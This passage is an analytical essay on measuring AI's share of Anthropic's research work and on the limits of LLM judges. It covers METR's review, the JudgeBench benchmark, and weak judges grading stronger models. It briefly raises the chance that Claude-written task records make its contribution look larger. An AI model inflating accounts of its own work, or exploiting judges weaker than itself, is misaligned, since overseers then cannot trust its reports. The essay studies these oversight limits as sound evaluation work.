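The February figure partly guards against this. Assuming AL3 work was already common then, models that often mistook it for AL4 would have rated more than 1% of the work AL4. Their specificity must therefore have been about 99%. If it was still that high in August, such mistakes account for less than 1 of the 26 points, and the rise is real.

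Specificity may have fallen. As Claude took on larger tasks, more of the work was probably borderline, where mistakes are most likely. Anthropic may also have changed the rating model. And if the raters rely on records that Claude wrote, better-written records could make its contribution look larger. The index is good evidence that Claude's role grew a great deal in six months, but weaker evidence that its share is 26% rather than 18% or 35%.

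METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, issued an outside review in November after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which researchers used largely as an assistant. That finding fits an index that puts most of the work at AL3, but the review measured the speed of progress and didn't test the models' ratings.

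METR warned that the acceleration it estimated may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Messier research might not have sped up as much. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

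In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

A better check would have the people who supervised each task rate it on the same scale, without seeing the models' ratings. A random sample of 200 tasks would estimate the AL4 share to within about 6 percentage points. It would also show how often people and the models disagree about whether a task is AL3 or AL4.

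### JudgeBench's pairs with one correct answer

If Claude's research improves, it will become harder to rate. Any judge's task gets harder when the model being rated becomes more capable than the judge. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on difficult questions where only one of two answers is objectively correct.

They argue that a judge should first consider whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and last whether its style is good. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2" because it at least attempts the question. But a correct answer should beat a wrong one, however well the wrong one is written.

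To build the test, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o hard questions with known answers, in academic subjects, logic, mathematics and programming. They sampled several answers to each question and kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They then paired a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. GPT-4o wrote both, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The test has 350 pairs.

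With the Arena-Hard prompt, which asks the judge to solve the problem first, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in about 57% of pairs, only slightly better than chance. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, scored about 75% on the same pairs, and by early 2025 its successor o3-mini had reached about 81%. Models have improved at mathematics and programming since then, so GPT-4o's old score isn't a good guide to current judges.

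The comparison with chance also depends on how the benchmark scores verdicts. A judge sees each pair in both orders and must favour the correct answer overall. If its preference flips when the order changes, it gets no credit. A judge that tossed a new coin each time would therefore score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0%. To score 50% by chance, a judge would have to pick one answer at random and choose the same answer in both orders.

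GPT-4o may be a more accurate judge than its 57% score suggests, because Tan and colleagues count a pair as a failure if the verdict flips when the answers are swapped. If GPT-4o's verdict flipped on 20 of every 100 pairs, it was right on 57 of the other 80, or 71%. Counting flips as failures makes sense for researchers who need a reliable verdict on every pair. A judge like this would still be informative for an average over many prompts if the answers were shown in random order.

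The pairs are also designed to be harder than ordinary ones, especially for GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues reason that a model that can't solve a question consistently will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The judge would presumably do much better on questions it always solves.

### Judges weaker than the model they judge

The hardest questions matter most when the judged model is stronger than the judge. Suppose a judge can check answers to 70 of 100 problems and accepts any fluent answer to the other 30. If two models both solve the 70 easier problems, but one solves 10 of the hard ones and the other solves 25, the judge gives both 100%, although their true scores are 80% and 95%.

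If the second model were compressed into the first, the same judge would miss the loss, so a retention ratio of 100% is weak evidence that the compressed model kept abilities the judge lacks. Human labels can correct the judge's scores, but Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed.

An LLM judge can grade a task it can't do itself, but it needs a way to check the result that is easier than producing it. Researchers can provide one.

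A reference solution works best when a question has one correct answer that is easy to recognise, because the judge then only has to find the final answer and compare it with the reference. Tan and colleagues used a similar method to build JudgeBench. They had the smaller GPT-4o-mini extract GPT-4o's solutions and decide whether they were correct, as a second check on a program that compared answers. Where the two disagreed, the researchers checked the answers themselves and found that the program had rejected correct ones because of their formatting.

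The reference answer has to come from a more reliable source than the judge. When GPT-4o writes its own solution before judging, as it did with the Arena-Hard prompt, the reference is wrong whenever GPT-4o can't solve the problem. That may explain why its accuracy on JudgeBench wasn't far above 50% even with this step. Even a correct reference may not help if a strong model finds a shorter proof, because a weak judge may be unable to tell whether that proof is valid.

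A tool can let a judge test an answer instead of relying on its own opinion. A weak judge may miss a bug in a long program, but it can run the program and read the error message. But the judge can test only what the tool covers. GDPval's automated grader runs in an environment with Python and no internet access, so it couldn't properly grade programs in other languages or tasks that required finding music online. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for reasons like these. A program that passes every test may still fail in cases nobody tested.

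A rubric lets experts decide in advance what a good answer must contain. For example, someone who knows a machine-learning paper well can specify that a reproduction must use a particular learning rate and report a particular comparison. The judge can then check for each item without having to understand why it matters. This works when each item describes something visible in the answer, but an item such as "The analysis is sound" still requires the judge to evaluate the analysis itself.

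Rubrics are least helpful when the judged model does better than the experts expected. If a model's response warns of a dangerous drug interaction that none of the physicians listed, HealthBench gives it no extra points.

Researchers can test whether any of these aids is sufficient before relying on it. Tan and colleagues' method works with any questions that have an answer key, so researchers can collect the strong model's own right and wrong answers and have the weaker judge grade them with the reference, tool or rubric it will use later. They should include questions that the strong model only sometimes gets right, because its mistakes there are probably the hardest to detect. If the judge passes most of the wrong answers, its high scores don't show that the strong model can solve such problems.
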